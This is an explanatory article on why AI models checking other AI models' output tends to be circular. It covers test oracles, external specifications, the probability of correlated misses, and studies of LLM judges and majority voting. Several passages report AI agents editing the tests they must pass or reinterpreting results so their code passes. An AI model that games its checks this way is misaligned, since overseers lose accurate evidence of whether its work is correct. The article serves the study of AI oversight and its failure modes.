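# Circularity when AI models check AI output, and tests and specifications as external references

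## What makes a check circular

A check is circular when it relies on the same assumptions as the work being checked. The problem is much older than AI, but it has grown because language models now write an increasing share of new software and text, and people often use other language models to check it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a team uses a second model, the judge, to evaluate the first model's output. Human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume, but a judge that misinterprets the task in the same way as the first model will approve its mistake. The usual remedy is to check against something outside both models, such as a test, a written specification or a machine-checked proof. How well that works depends a good deal on where the test or specification came from.

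In an invented example, a company's contract prices online storage at 10 cents a unit for the first 1,000 units in a month and 8 cents for each unit above that. A developer asks a model to write the billing function, and the model interprets the rule to mean that a customer who passes 1,000 units pays 8 cents for all of them. The code looks sensible because businesses use both kinds of discount. But for a customer with 1,500 units, the function returns $120 instead of the $140 owed under the contract.

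The model also writes a test, which runs the function on 1,500 units and expects $120. The test passes, so the function's error will go unnoticed until someone in accounts calculates the amount by hand. Suppose a colleague then writes the same test using a worked example from the contract, which gives $140. This test fails immediately. The two tests differ only in the expected amount, and their usefulness as checks depends on whether that amount came from the model or the contract.

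The *producer* is the model or agent whose output is being checked, here the model that wrote the billing function. The *checker* judges the output and can be a second model, a test suite, a proof checker or a person. The expected value in each test is its *test oracle*, which determines what result counts as correct. The contract is an *external reference*, a statement of what is correct that somebody set without using the producer's output and that does not change with it.

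The last clause of that definition matters because agents can often edit the tests they must pass. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design computer chips, calls it especially dangerous when an agent repairs its own test until the implementation passes. Even when the test was wrong, the edit changes what counts as correct, and the paper recommends that someone review it separately.

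Both faults occur in practice. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 trials in which AI agents wrote finite element code, which engineers use to compute how structures deform, and the code failed an independent benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or error. For example, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter both in its code and in the expected results of its tests, so the code passed those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. In 30 trials, some of which may be among the 71, the agent dealt with a mismatch by altering the test or reinterpreting what the result meant. Because the sample includes only failed trials, neither figure shows how often an agent's own test is misleading when it passes.

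### Two ways to write down what is correct

An external reference need not be in a form that a computer can apply directly. The contract is ordinary prose, so a person or a model must interpret it before judging a program against it. Two common methods remove that step.

An *executable specification* is a statement of required behaviour that a computer can run against a program and mark as met or broken. For the billing function it might read: given a customer with 1,500 units in March, when the invoice goes out, the total is $140. A *formal specification* is a required property in a logical language, so that someone can prove that a program has it. Here, with the bill in cents, the property would be:

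bill(n) = 10 × min(n, 1000) + 8 × max(n − 1000, 0), for every whole number n ≥ 0.

The executable example checks one case, while a proof of the formula covers all of them. A test suite checks only a sample of cases, and a badly chosen sample can miss a fault. At 600 units, both readings of the contract give $60, so a suite copied faithfully from the contract would pass the faulty function if it never tested above 1,000 units.

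Neither form guarantees that the content is right. If the producer misreads the contract before writing the formula, the formula will precisely express the misreading, and a program that conforms to it perfectly will still be wrong.

### The oracle problem

Very often, a test can't include the right answer because nobody knows it. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey, defines the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. This is the bottleneck in testing, since producing inputs is comparatively easy and researchers have automated much of it. In the extreme case, which the survey takes from earlier work, people wrote the program "in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, the users of a climate simulation would not need to run it if they already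 knew the correct output.

Barr and colleagues measure oracles against a *ground truth*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. A test oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle can be both. The producer's billing test is neither, since it accepts $120, which is wrong, and would reject $140, which is right. An oracle that rejects correct behaviour or requires wrong behaviour is a *false oracle*, and someone may break a working program to satisfy it.

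Testers can find some faults without knowing the full answer. They can look for failures that anyone would recognize, such as a crash, or compare the program with an earlier version or a second program that another team wrote separately. They can also test a relation between two runs. In the billing case, a tester who doesn't know any correct bill might still require that the bill never fall as usage rises. The faulty function breaks this rule, since 1,000 units cost $100 and 1,001 units cost $80.08. But if the company had agreed to a discount on all units, the rule would be a false oracle, because correct code would break it too. The tester therefore still needs some basis for the rule.

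When none of these methods works, a person decides. According to Barr and colleagues, Alan Turing was the first to see that the tester who makes this decision should be someone other than the program's developer.

Language models make oracles easy to write, but justifying their verdicts is still difficult. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a model supplied, determined or validated the oracle. For each study they identified the "source of authority", meaning what a person would point to in defending a verdict. Two assertions with identical wording can have different sources, such as a written requirement and a model's guess. In 42 of the 83 studies, the verdict depended on no external specification. That figure slightly overstates the problem, because a few of the 42 relied on a person, a separate implementation or an earlier version of the program.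 But by the review's breakdown, 31 of them relied on the code under test, its existing tests or the model's own knowledge. An oracle derived from the current code will detect later changes but miss a bug that is already there.

Mughal and Bilal count a description of intended behaviour as a specification even if a model wrote it, provided that someone can inspect it. That is a reasonable test of whether a verdict can be challenged, but it is too weak to establish independence. The producer could write "customers above 1,000 units pay 8 cents for every unit" at the top of the billing file, where anyone could read it, but this would still be the producer's own interpretation of the pricing rule.

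### From what people need to what the tests check

So far the contract has stood in for the truth about billing, but it is one link in a chain, and errors can occur above or below it. The standard account of the upper part comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that basic issues puzzled them both, including control and what it means to refine a requirement, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood these issues better.

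Their definitions, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page sets out for students, distinguish how things are from how someone wants them to be. A *requirement* is something the customer wants from the project. A *domain assumption* describes the surrounding world as it is, with or without the software. A *specification* is also something wanted, but a programmer can implement it directly, and it helps to satisfy the requirement.

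Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, apply this scheme to programs that AI agents write. They use R for the requirement, S for the written specification, W for the assumptions about the environment, P for the program and T for the tests, each of which pairs an input with an oracle. Development has succeeded when two things hold:

S ∧ W ⊨ R and P ⊨ S.

In words, the program meets the specification, and if the specification holds and the assumptions about the world are true, people get what they need.

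A producer works from its interpretation of S, which Sion and April write as Ŝ, rather than from S itself. If it writes both the program and the tests from Ŝ, the two can agree perfectly with each other while both disagree with S, as happened with the $120 bill. This requires no cheating or pressure to pass. A less noticeable failure can occur even when Ŝ equals S. The producer understands the rule and implements it correctly but tests only the cases it thought of, so a later change can break the other cases without any test failing.

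Sion and April divide the distance between R and the behaviour of the running program into four gaps. The billing cases in the table are invented.

| Gap | Lies between | In the billing example | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | R and S | Both parties meant to exclude trial months, and the contract omits this | A person approves what the checker must demonstrate |
| Conformance | S and P | The function charges 8 cents for all 1,500 units | A check of the program against S |
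| Evaluation | The tests the producer can see and S | No visible test goes above 1,000 units | Tests that the producer never sees |
| Model | W and real use | The meter counts an interrupted upload twice | Evidence from the running system |

A check against S can close only the conformance gap. The evaluation gap needs a further precaution, because a producer that works until the visible tests pass may satisfy little beyond those tests. Hidden tests address this as long as the producer never sees them. The requirement and model gaps are harder to close because in both cases the reference itself is wrong.

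In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the model gap using Jackson's example of an aeroplane that overshot a runway. The requirement was that the pilot could engage reverse thrust if and only if the plane was moving on the runway. The designers assumed that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels, and that turning wheels send pulses to a sensor, so they specified that reverse thrust should be available if and only if the sensor detected pulses. But the runway was wet and the wheels slid without turning, so the sensor detected no pulses and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The software met its specification, so a correct proof of the program (P) against the specification (S) would not have revealed the error, which was a false assumption about the world (W).

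The requirement gap raises the question of *specification faithfulness*, that is, whether a specification expresses what its author meant. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that every mechanical check, including a proof, compares a program with a stated property and cannot establish whether that property was the right one. Ghanem leaves that decision to whoever the system is meant to serve. With an external reference, the remaining doubt is therefore about the reference itself, a document that is usually shorter than the program and easier for a person to judge.

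### What a producer and a checker can share

Suppose the billing company adds a second language model to review the function before release. This reviewer could repeat the producer's mistake for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

The two models may share *training*, since models learn from overlapping collections of public text and code. If most of the billing code in those collections applies the discount to all units, both models will tend toward that reading.

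The producer and the checker may share *context*. The reviewer sees the function, a comment above it that explains the 8-cent rate, and a passing test that expects $120, so it has absorbed the producer's interpretation before it reaches a verdict. Sion and April note that handing the tests to a separate agent helps only if that agent does not inherit Ŝ by reading the producer's code, reasoning or tests. A checker that has seen none of these has *context independence*.

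The code's author and its reviewer may also both lack *any outside statement of what is right*. Without the contract, the reviewer can't establish whether $120 or $140 is correct. It can still judge whether the code is tidy, whether it crashes and whether it does what the comment describes. Those checks can catch real bugs, but not the misread discount.

Replacing the reviewer with a model from another developer, which gives *model independence*, addresses only the shared training, and only in part. Ghanem lists six dimensions that two roles can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and context, method of verification, and what the check is against. Switching developers changes the training procedure and vendor and part of the model lineage, but the training data usually still overlap. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) reach the same view in *LLM-Evaluation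 Tropes*, drawing on research on search engines, where models now judge which documents are relevant to a query. They consider reserving a family of models for judging alone, but warn that the bias may persist because of overlapping training data.

BM25 is a long-established formula for ranking search results. If researchers defined the relevant documents as the top ten that BM25 retrieves, BM25 would score perfectly, and as Dietz and colleagues remark, nobody would accept that evaluation. Using one language model both to rank documents and to grade the ranking is circular in the same way, though it is easier to overlook.

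Changing the model does not supply the missing contract. Kumar and colleagues use information theory to explain that a judge cannot recover, from its input alone, a distinction that the input does not carry. In their example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not allow an estimate. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in all three runs, which is understandable because the answer declined to guess. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

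The effect also appeared in a larger test. Kumar and colleagues ran three judges, the most expensive priced at 10 to 17 times the cheapest, on a public collection of claims paired with source documents. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and sound items, where 0.5 is chance. The best judge scored 0.587 without the source documents, while the worst scored 0.775 with them. On this task, access to the source improved accuracy far more than using a better model did. The judges were still unreliable with the source, since a score of 0.775 leaves many errors. The claims were also in prose, so the figures may not apply to code, where a program's own text reveals more about its purpose.

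The circularity claim, which Zietsman (2026) makes about AI code review in particular, is that approval from a checker with no external reference adds little evidence that the output is right, because the producer's errors are disproportionately ones that such a checker misses. The claim also says that an external reference restores much of the lost evidence. Both parts are matters of degree. For the claim to hold, producer and checker must show *correlated failure*, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. The size of that excess determines how much a second model's check is worth. It remains to be seen how much the excess shrinks when the checker is a different model or starts from a fresh context, and how much more a test, a specification or a proof adds. Each of these can be incomplete or wrong, a producer can learn to satisfy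 it without doing the job, and the same models may have written it.

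## What probability theory says about shared failures

Suppose two reviewers each miss 14% of the bugs in a program. If their misses were independent, about 2% of the bugs would get past both (0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196). If they always missed the same bugs, 14% would get past both, and the second reviewer would catch nothing the first had missed. Zietsman's case against AI code review is, in effect, that two language models are close to the 14% end of that range.

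Zietsman argues from three premises. First, a reviewer without a specification can compare the code only with itself. Second, combining several fallible judges makes a verdict more reliable only if they fail independently, a condition from ensemble learning, which pools the predictions of several models. Third, two models from the same family do not fail independently, because they share an architecture, training data and a reward signal. Zietsman concludes that their *joint miss rate*, the share of errors that both miss, approaches the miss rate of either one alone.

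Zietsman also ran three small experiments, but calls the argument "structural, not empirical", so the premises have to support the conclusion by themselves. They support a weaker one, because a second reviewer can help without being independent of the first. For any two checkers A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

The joint rate equals A's rate only if B misses every bug that A misses. When both checkers have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the joint rate is m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 14%, the joint rate is 1.96% when ρ is 0, 7.98% when ρ is 0.5 and 14% when ρ is 1. Zietsman's conclusion is the limiting case in which ρ is 1. The premises give good reason to expect ρ to be above zero, but they don't establish how far above.

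### Why difficult cases are enough

Failures can be correlated even when the checkers have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report about a different kind of redundancy. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. They modelled the plan on hardware, where spare components fail more or less independently.

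In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each input x has a value θ(x), the proportion of a population of programmers whose program would fail on x. Someone picks two programs from this population at random, with neither choice affecting the other. On a particular input, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall rate, one averages θ² over all the inputs that occur in use. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

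P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the variance is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds it. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, two programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never met and learned from different books.

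The reason is that when the first program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 for independent coins.

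The excess is small there because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. It can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.00336% of uses, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate is therefore no sign of independence, which depends on how evenly the failures are spread.

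A program's logic can also make some inputs more likely to expose errors, regardless of how its programmers think. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs whose output is "true" if any of several internal conditions is true. An error that wrongly makes one condition false has no visible effect while another condition is true. Two programs with unrelated errors of this kind will both appear correct on most inputs but fail together on the few where neither error is hidden. Bishop divides the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. For this design, the ratio is roughly one over the probability that the correct output is "false", so if that happens on a tenth of inputs, joint failures are about ten times as frequent as independence predicts.

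The same algebra applies to checkers if x is a bug and θ(x) is the probability that a checker misses it. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) worked this out for two rounds of the same method, such as two inspections of the same code. The second round always finds fewer new bugs than it would if the two rounds missed bugs independently, unless every bug is equally hard to find.

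Two runs of one language model fit these assumptions well if both start from the same prompt and neither sees the other's answer. For a given bug, the runs are independent draws, and the model's blind spots are the bugs with θ close to 1. Zietsman's limiting case occurs when θ is always exactly 0 or 1, because θ² then equals θ. This happens when someone repeats a check that always returns the same verdict.

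Adding checkers can increase the number of misses if they decide by majority vote. This cannot happen under the rule used so far, which counts a bug as caught if either checker flags it, though an extra checker may then add false alarms. If 60% of a population of checkers would get a case wrong, a panel of three gets it wrong 64.8% of the time under majority voting, and larger panels do worse. Even where voting helps, it helps less than the independence formula predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, the formula predicts that five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen.

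### Adding a check of a different kind

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from one population, so the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that restriction. If method A misses bug x with probability θA(x) and method B misses it with probability θB(x), then

P(both miss) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

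The covariance is positive when the same bugs tend to be hard for both methods. If the two methods are identical, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. It can also be zero, or negative if each method is good at catching bugs that are hard for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence predicts.

Return to the reviewers who each miss 14% of bugs, and suppose that the bugs are of two kinds. Ordinary slips make up 90% of them, and a reviewer misses each with probability 0.05. The other 10% are misreadings of the contract, which a reviewer who has not seen the contract misses with probability 0.95. One reviewer then misses

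0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%,

and two reviewers, independent on each bug, both miss

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 9.25%.

Almost all the remaining bugs are misreadings. The correlation between the reviewers' misses is about 0.6, even though the calculation's only assumption about shared training is the two miss rates.

A test suite that misses half of all bugs, whatever their kind, is far worse than a reviewer by itself. But its misses are independent of the reviewer's, so if it replaces the second reviewer, the two together miss 0.5 × 14%, or 7%, of bugs. Getting below 7% with reviewers alone would take seven of them. The table also includes two other test suites that miss half of all bugs overall.

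| Added to one reviewer | Slips it misses | Misreadings it misses | All bugs it misses | Bugs both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer | 5% | 95% | 14% | 9.25% |
| Tests equally good on both kinds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 7% |
| Tests with the reviewer's blind spot | 45% | 95% | 50% | 11.05% |
| Tests taken from the contract | 55% | 5% | 50% | 2.95% |

The three test suites would score the same on a benchmark that counted the bugs each caught, but the last leaves about a quarter as many bugs as the one that shares the reviewer's blind spot. Tests written by a model that has misread the contract would belong in the third row. They would have no advantage there over a review, and a second reviewer would be the better choice.

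A different kind of check can also be too weak to beat a second reviewer. The second reviewer misses 66% of the bugs that the first missed (9.25 ÷ 14), so a test suite that is equally good on both kinds of bug does better only if it misses less than 66% of them. If every bug were equally hard, with a miss rate of 14%, two reviewers would leave 1.96% of bugs undetected, while one reviewer and the test suite would leave 7%.

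Littlewood, Popov and colleagues had data on students whom researchers had trained to check two simulated railway signalling programs, either by reading the code or by running tests. Each program contained eight known faults, and the analysis covered 27 code readers and 36 testers. For each fault, the proportion who failed to find it is an estimate of θ.

In one program the covariance was negative. Two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3% of the faults and two rounds of testing 32.9%, but one round of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected under independence. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, but one round of each would still leave the fewest faults, 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for two rounds of reading and 28.2% for two of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculated these figures from individual miss rates, assuming that two people's misses are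 independent for any given fault, and did not observe pairs at work.

The type of fault explains some of the difference. Some faults involved a rule for turning the layout of track sections into labels that the program could read. Code readers missed 70% of these, and testers missed 29%. Of the remaining faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. This may be because readers had to apply the rule themselves, while testers only had to notice that a train was in the wrong place.

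Littlewood and colleagues prove that mixing two methods is better than repeating either one if both would do equally well when repeated. Otherwise, mixing can be worse than repeating the better method. Even a negative covariance guarantees only that the mixture beats the worse of the two repeated methods. A team choosing a second check therefore needs to know how well it finds the bugs that the first one misses, and the second check's overall score can be a poor guide to that.

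### When the producer supplies the bugs

The worked example took the mix of bugs as given, but in practice it depends on the producer. The producer makes more mistakes on some tasks than on others, and if those are also the tasks on which the checker is weak, the checker's average score will flatter it. Littlewood and Miller's formula covers this too, with the producer as one method and the checker as the other. If e(x) is the chance that the producer makes an error on task x, and m(x) is the chance that the checker would miss it, the checker's miss rate on the producer's actual errors is

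E[m] + Cov(e, m) / E[e].

Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy. The producer gets 1% of these wrong, and the reviewer would miss 5% of the errors. The other 10% are hard. The producer gets 30% of these wrong, and the reviewer would miss 95% of the errors. If a researcher planted one bug in every task, the reviewer would miss 14% of the bugs. But more than three quarters of the producer's own errors are in the hard tasks, so the reviewer would miss 74% of the producer's errors overall.

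This example puts the circularity claim in numbers. If giving the reviewer the contract reduced its miss rate on hard tasks from 95% to 10%, its miss rate on the producer's errors would fall from 74% to about 9%. Switching to another developer's model would not supply the contract, so it would help only if that model were better on the hard tasks. Zietsman makes the same distinction: "Diversity reduces correlation. Specification eliminates circularity." "Eliminates" is too strong, because a reviewer can misread a contract just as it can misread a program.

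### Agents that read the same evidence

Two checkers can fail together because a case is hard, or because both relied on the same wrong information, even if neither reasoned badly. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI agents that must approve risky operations by vote. In one of its cases, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A faulty monitor reports that no queries are running on the copy, when there are three. Every reviewer that relies on this monitor has the same reason to approve the deletion, whichever company built the reviewer.

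He and Yu use the term *epistemic fault domain* for the set of reviewers that one upstream fault can reach. They count the smallest number of upstream faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of the five use the same monitor, that number is one, so the five votes give no protection against a single bad source. Adding reviewers while still requiring only three approvals cannot raise that number. The remedy is to give reviewers separate sources or to require more approvals.

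The underlying formula resembles the earlier ones. Let F₁ and F₂ record whether each of two reviewers fails, and let Z record whether the shared source is faulty. Then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z]).

The last term is the dependence that the shared source creates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the monitor is wrong 5% of the time, and that a reviewer using it approves a harmful deletion 90% of the time when the monitor is wrong and 2% of the time when it is right. One reviewer then approves 6.4% of harmful deletions. Two reviewers who share the monitor both approve 4.1% of them, ten times the 0.41% expected if each used a separate monitor and the monitors went wrong independently.

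The other term, E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)], is the dependence that remains once the state of the source is known. Eckhardt and Lee assume that the corresponding term in their model is zero, meaning that for a given case, one program's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. A reviewer that sees another reviewer's verdict first and tends to follow it violates this assumption. Joint misses will then be even more frequent than E[θ²].

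He and Yu simulated votes in which an action needed two of three approvals. When all three reviewers shared one faulty source, three copies of the same model approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time, and three different models did so 96.8% of the time. When three copies of one model used separate sources, only one of which was faulty, the rate fell to 6.7%. These numbers illustrate the formula but are not evidence about real models, because He and Yu set the probability that each simulated reviewer would be misled. They also left out faults common to a whole model family, which would have affected all three copies whatever they read. They wrote 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

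An external reference can itself cause shared failures, since an error in a specification would mislead every reviewer that relies on it. In the experiments on multiple program versions, Bishop found that the specification was the main cause of the faults the versions shared.

### What has to be measured

None of these formulas gives the size of the correlation. If two reviewers each miss 14% of bugs, the laws of probability allow them to miss anywhere from 0 to 14% jointly. Eckhardt and Lee's model narrows this range to between 1.96% and 14% for checkers of the same kind, so the second checker could still be very useful or worthless. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that people must measure the degree of dependence rather than assume it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson did so in a 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, and they rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.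 The formulas also describe averages, so a particular pair can be much better or worse.

Shared failures were close to impossible to measure in the software that prompted this research. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions of a control program that vote once a second, each failing about once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system has roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they don't, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. To justify the one in 100 million figure, engineers would have to show that joint failures are extremely rare, which takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. If a system is meant to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, testing ten copies side by side would take over 100,000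 years on average to produce one failure.

AI reviewers are much easier to study, because they miss bugs often enough to count. Estimating θ for one case used to require many separately written programs, which Littlewood and colleagues thought unrealistic for a new project. With a language model, a researcher can run the same check a hundred times on the same bug. Finding a suitable set of bugs is harder. A bug that every checker misses goes unrecorded unless someone knows the right answer by other means, so a sample of discovered bugs will make joint misses look too rare. Researchers can plant bugs instead, but as the reviewer with the 14% and 74% miss rates shows, planted bugs can be very misleading unless they resemble the producer's own.

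## How often different models give the same wrong answer

Researchers can use public leaderboards to estimate how correlated models' errors are, which probability theory alone does not determine. A leaderboard stores many models' answers to the same questions and an answer key, so a researcher can compare the mistakes of any two models without running either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues did this for two sets of multiple-choice questions. 349 models had answered 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models had answered 14,042 on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard.

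The measure counts how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It excludes other questions because overall agreement mostly reflects accuracy. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

When two models both answered a Hugging Face question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Most of these questions had ten options, and random choice among the wrong ones would give 13%. On Helm, where every question had four options, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

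These rates are not the share of errors that a second model would miss. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and raises an alarm when its answer differs from the producer's. An error gets through only if the checker is wrong too and picks the same option, so

P(error passes) = P(checker wrong, given producer wrong) × P(same answer, given both wrong).

The 42% and 60% estimate only the last factor. An appendix gives a figure closer to the product. In both sets, a typical pair of models from different developers gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, that is 30% to 34% of each model's errors, so the checker would expose about two thirds of the producer's errors. A real reviewer might do better, since checking an answer can be easier than finding it. It might also do worse, because it would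 see the producer's answer and could adopt its misreadings, whereas these models never saw each other's answers.

### What makes two models agree

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how agreement on errors changes with each trait of a pair of models, holding the other traits fixed. In the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more.

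On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer made them only 2.2 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer. Accuracy mattered far more: if each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average, the pair was nearly 14 points more likely to agree than an average pair. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points. This is a problem for a team that wants an independent checker, because the obvious choice is a strong model from another developer, and strong models tend to make the same mistakes.

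### A judge that grades with its own answers

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. They treated the judge's own answers as the answer key and marked another model right whenever it agreed with the judge. This goes wrong in two ways. If both models choose the same wrong option, the judge marks an error as correct. If the judge is wrong and the other model is right, the judge marks a correct answer as an error. Therefore

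judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right).

In the invented example below, the judge is right on 80% of questions. When the judge and either the weaker or the stronger model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| Model being graded | True accuracy | Right along with the judge | Right where the judge is wrong | Same wrong answer as the judge | Score from the judge |
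|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 55% | 5% | 9% | 64% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 78% | 12% | 4.8% | 82.8% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Copy of the judge | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100% |

The weaker model's score rises because it is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so it loses few points to the judge's mistakes and gains points when it makes the same ones. The stronger model's score falls because it is often right on those questions. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with every judge on Helm, and some judges inflated the scores of models from their own developer considerably more than others. These effects can occur even if a judge doesn't favour its own writing, which is a separate bias.

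### Similarity between a judge and the model it grades

Judges usually read an answer and decide whether it is right, without writing down their own answer first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this arrangement. They measured the similarity of two models with a statistic called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

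Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. It is calculated from the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so if one model gives an option 0.7 and the other gives it 0.6, that option contributes 0.42. Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they actually agree on 76%, κ is 0.31. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

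Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to the graded models separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the models averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because strong models deserve high scores and also resemble strong judges. When they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

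Similarity also affects how much one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, a small model labels examples and a larger model trains on those labels. Goel and colleagues ran this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the small models' average of 79.2%. The gains were larger where the two models were less similar at the start (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap).

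To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues trained other copies of the larger models on the true answers. The students trained on the small model's labels correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the small model got right and these copies got wrong. The researchers attribute these successes to knowledge that the small model had and the larger one lacked. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student has little such knowledge to pass on.

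They also compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that similarity rose with accuracy, as Kim and colleagues had found with their own measure.

### Majority votes among several models

If models made different mistakes, a vote among them would cancel many of them out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 87% appears to be averaged over questions rather than over pairs of models, so it may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm.

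*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a similar test with nine judges from seven model families. In the MNLI and SNLI sets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations.

| Questions | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
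| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. On the Colombian questions, the majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which scored 74.6% on average. If their errors had been independent, 15 models with that average accuracy would have scored about 98% by majority vote, so shared errors made the vote much less accurate.

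Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average pairwise error correlation of φ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) independent ones. On MNLI φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 items where all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

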